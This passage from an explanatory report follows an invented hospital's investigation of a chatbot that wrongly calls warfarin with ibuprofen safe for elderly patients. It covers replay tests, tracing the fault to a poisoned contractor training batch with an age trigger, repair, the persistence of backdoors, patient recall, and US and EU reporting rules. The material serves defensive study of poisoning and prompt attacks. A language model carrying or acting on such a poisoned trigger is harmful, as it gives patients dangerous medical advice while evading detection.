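- the retrieved passages, with each document's version and checksum
- the answer before and after filtering, and any alarms it raised

The hospital should also keep the file of every model version it has released, every data batch used, and a list of which batches went into each version. At about 20 kilobytes per answer, logging 10,000 answers a day takes 73 gigabytes a year, which costs very little to store. Few people should be able to read the log, because it contains health information, and nobody should be able to edit it, because an insider could then erase the evidence. Goh and colleagues also propose logging every blocked request and making the hospital's IT security team responsible for the logs.

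### Stopping the harm first

Suppose a 78-year-old patient on warfarin pastes a website paragraph praising ibuprofen into the invented hospital's chatbot and asks about knee pain. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen is safe, so staff suspect that the paragraph manipulated it. But 20 days earlier the hospital had released a new version of the model, trained on two additional batches of synthetic conversations. The chatbot also now keeps notes from earlier conversations.

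The hospital should act before it knows the cause. The fault may not be limited to one pair of drugs, so the software should stop answering any questions about high-risk drugs, roughly 1,500 a day, and send those patients to a pharmacist. The block should be in the surrounding software rather than in the system prompt. Returning to the previous model now might help, but if the cause is a leaflet or a prompt, the switch would not fix the fault and could give staff false confidence.

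Before anyone repairs anything, the IT team should copy the model, prompt, document library and logs, and investigators should work only on the copy.

### Replaying the conversation

The investigators change one part of the logged conversation at a time and run each version through the model 40 times. A pharmacist counts the answers that call the combination safe.

| Replay | Unsafe answers out of 40 | What a sharp fall would point to | What it would not prove |
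|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 30 | | |
| Pasted paragraph removed | 29 | Manipulation through the patient's message | That the patient intended it |
| Approved system prompt | 31 | A changed prompt | That the change was malicious |
| No retrieved documents | 28 | A false or malicious passage | That the model is sound, because the passage may contain a trigger |
| Memory cleared | 30 | A false saved entry | How the entry got there |
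| All four changes together | 29 | A fault somewhere in the input | Which part is at fault |
| Previous model version | 1 | A fault that arrived with the update | That someone planted it |
| Unrelated model | 0 | A fault in the hospital's own model | That the input is harmless, because the other model may resist it better |

The pasted paragraph made no visible difference, so the obvious suspect was the wrong one. The fault almost certainly came with the update.

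The run with all four changes helps keep investigators from wrongly blaming the model when there is more than one cause. If a malicious prompt and a false leaflet were each enough to cause the unsafe answer, removing only one would leave the number of unsafe answers high, so the single-change runs would not reveal either cause.

Removing the documents can also mislead investigators, because a model with nothing to quote may decline to answer. If the count falls, they should repeat the run with the regulator's approved leaflet in place of the retrieved one.

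If the previous version had been just as unsafe, the fault could have been in the base model that both versions share or in older training data. If the unrelated model had also called the pair safe, investigators would have suspected the input, although two models can learn the same error from the web.

Repeated runs are necessary because the model's answers vary. Even at the 75% unsafe rate in this case, one replay in four would look normal. No unsafe answers in 40 runs is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%. Chance alone often produces differences larger than that between 30 and 28 unsafe answers. To detect a real difference of 10 percentage points even weakly, the hospital would need about 160 runs of each version. The eight sets here contain 320 answers, which a pharmacist can sort in about 80 minutes at 15 seconds each.

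If the exact copy produces no unsafe answers, the original unsafe answer may have been a rare error, or the log may be incomplete. Staff should also compare the logged answer with what the patient saw, because malicious software on the patient's device could have changed the text on the screen.

### Tracing the fault to a batch

The investigators next change details of the patient. When the patient is 50 instead of 78, only 2 of 40 answers are unsafe, so the fault depends on age. They then search the training data for conversations about warfarin and ibuprofen. The original 20,000 conversations include 60, all with the correct warning. One new batch from a contractor includes 70. Of these, 52 call the combination safe, and all 52 concern patients over 75.

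That pattern is strong evidence of a fault in the batch, but the teacher model might have produced it without any tampering. The hospital can check by giving the same 70 questions to the same version of the teacher. If the teacher again calls the pair safe for older patients, it is faulty, and every other batch it wrote is suspect. If it gives the correct warning, someone probably changed the answers afterwards. If the file's checksum matches the one recorded on delivery, the change happened before the file reached the hospital.

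A hospital may know that someone altered a file without knowing who did. An upload from an employee's account does not prove that the employee made it, since an attacker may have stolen the password. Abtahi and colleagues point out that contracts can block close inspection of a supplier's model and that suppliers have reasons to deny or conceal a compromise. The hospital should therefore secure a contractual right to the records of how the data was generated before it buys any.

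### Repairing the chatbot

The repair depends on what the replays found:

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Patient's message | Block the route if possible and add the attack to the test set |
| System prompt | Restore the approved copy and change the passwords of everyone with editing rights |
| Document | Remove it from the library, the search index and stored answers |
| Memory | Delete the entry, then search other patients' memories for the same text |
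| Training batch | Return to the previous version, then retrain from the clean base model without the batch |
| Base model | Replace it with a model from another supplier and fine-tune again |

In this case the hospital can return to the previous version, but that version also gave one unsafe answer in 40, so the check against a drug interaction database should stay on.

Correcting the poisoned model would be cheaper than retraining from a clean one, but the evidence that it works is poor. Tian and Rizoiu's models learned to state corrected facts but often failed to use them. The attack in *Thought-Transfer* worked almost as well after training on clean data as before, and backdoors can also survive safety training.

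The hospital has little reason to risk targeted unlearning, which tries to remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest intact, because it has a clean base model and knows which batch to leave out when retraining. Unlearning is more attractive in theory, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* provides the closest evidence, and its method restored most original answers after researchers had written false facts directly into the weights. A false claim learned from dozens of conversations may be more spread out in the weights.

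The repaired chatbot should go through the full acceptance tests again, plus a few hundred new questions about the affected drugs and age group. If it gives no unsafe answers to 300 such questions, the true rate is probably below 1%.

### Finding the patients

The new version was in use for 20 days and answered about 300 ibuprofen questions a day, or about 6,000 in all. Suppose software finds 240 where the patient's message or medication list mentions a blood thinner. A pharmacist can read those conversations in eight hours. If 70 contain the false advice, staff should telephone those patients, starting with those who asked most recently, because a message in the patient portal may go unread for days.

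The caller should ask whether the patient is taking both drugs and has any signs of bleeding, and should warn the patient not to stop warfarin without medical advice. Staff also need to tell the treating doctor. Some patients won't have mentioned their blood thinner, so a public notice is necessary. If the faulty batch contains errors about other drugs, staff have to repeat the search for each of those drugs.

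### Duties in the United States

US duties depend mainly on whether the chatbot is legally a medical device. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, companies seeking authorisation for a device that can connect to the internet must submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. Section 524B doesn't mention data poisoning or prescribe a test for it.

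Reports of harm fall under a separate regulation, 21 CFR Part 803. Manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act quickly to prevent a serious risk to public health. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

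Many chatbots for clinicians are not medical devices under US law. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which decision-support functions the law excludes. According to the law firm Katten, a tool is probably outside device rules if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and explains its reasoning well enough for a clinician to evaluate it. The FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that gives clinicians a single recommendation, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

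Tools for patients are generally medical devices, according to the training organisation CITI Program. The invented hospital's chatbot probably counts as one because it tells individual patients which drugs they can combine. A general chatbot may not, even if millions of people ask it about their health, because the legal definition depends on what the maker intends the product to do. One company could therefore have to report a false answer about warfarin that another company would not have to report.

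These rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and took comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as the law firm Hall Render points out, so it creates no new duties.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to chatbots that qualify as devices. A tool that only looks up documents may not qualify, but one that applies them to a particular patient's treatment probably does. Manufacturers must take information security into account when they develop software. Article 87 requires them to report a serious incident within 15 days, a death or unexpected serious decline in health within 10 days, and a serious public health threat within two days.

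Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses poisoning, requiring high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", against manipulation of training data and pretrained components (European Commission, *Article 15*). But this requirement does not yet apply to medical chatbots. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

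The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the act's rules on serious incidents. Providers have 15 days to report in most cases, 10 after a death and two after a widespread infringement. For medical devices, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, so harm to a patient from bad advice falls under the device regulation. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so it probably has little effect on medical chatbots before 2028.

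Under Article 73, providers may not alter a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause until they have informed the authorities. Following this rule is good practice for any hospital now.

The two sets of rules may not stay separate. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the European Parliament wanted a single compliance route for medical technology, but the Council, which preferred parallel requirements, prevailed. A December 2025 Commission proposal would make device law the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

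Because its own developers fine-tuned the model, the invented hospital should ask a lawyer whether it counts as the manufacturer under US or EU law. It should also tell the contractor and any other hospital that uses the same data about the suspected manipulation, even if the law doesn't require it.

### Should attack testing be mandatory?

Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require tests against deliberate attacks, including poisoning, before a device goes on sale and throughout its use. They argue that FDA guidance concentrates on gradual loss of performance and that European law has no specific testing requirement for medical devices. That is still largely true, since Article 15 of the EU AI Act names poisoning but sets no test. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has required attack testing since August 2025 for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It covers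 only the most capable models and isn't aimed at a false claim about one drug.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups are also pressing for technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Goh and colleagues instead have the hospital's security team test independently for backdoors. Developers have better access to the model and data, but a company that finds poisoning in its own product has a reason not to disclose it.

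The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports regulation in proportion to risk but warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Its warning is about regulation in general rather than attack testing in particular. The EU's experience gives this argument some support, since lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late and compliance was costing more than expected.

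The FDA may accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would suit faults that appear soon after release, but it is riskier for a backdoor whose trigger has yet to appear. The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so quick agreement is unlikely.

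Prompt attacks and data poisoning need different testing rules. Regulators could reasonably require tests of prompt attacks now, because they are inexpensive, repeatable and easy to score against a control. Backdoor scanners miss so many kinds of trigger that a pass is weak evidence that a model is clean, and making a pass compulsory could lead hospitals to believe a poisoned model is safe. For poisoning, it would be more useful to require developers to keep their data records, let investigators see them and report suspected tampering even when no patient has been hurt.
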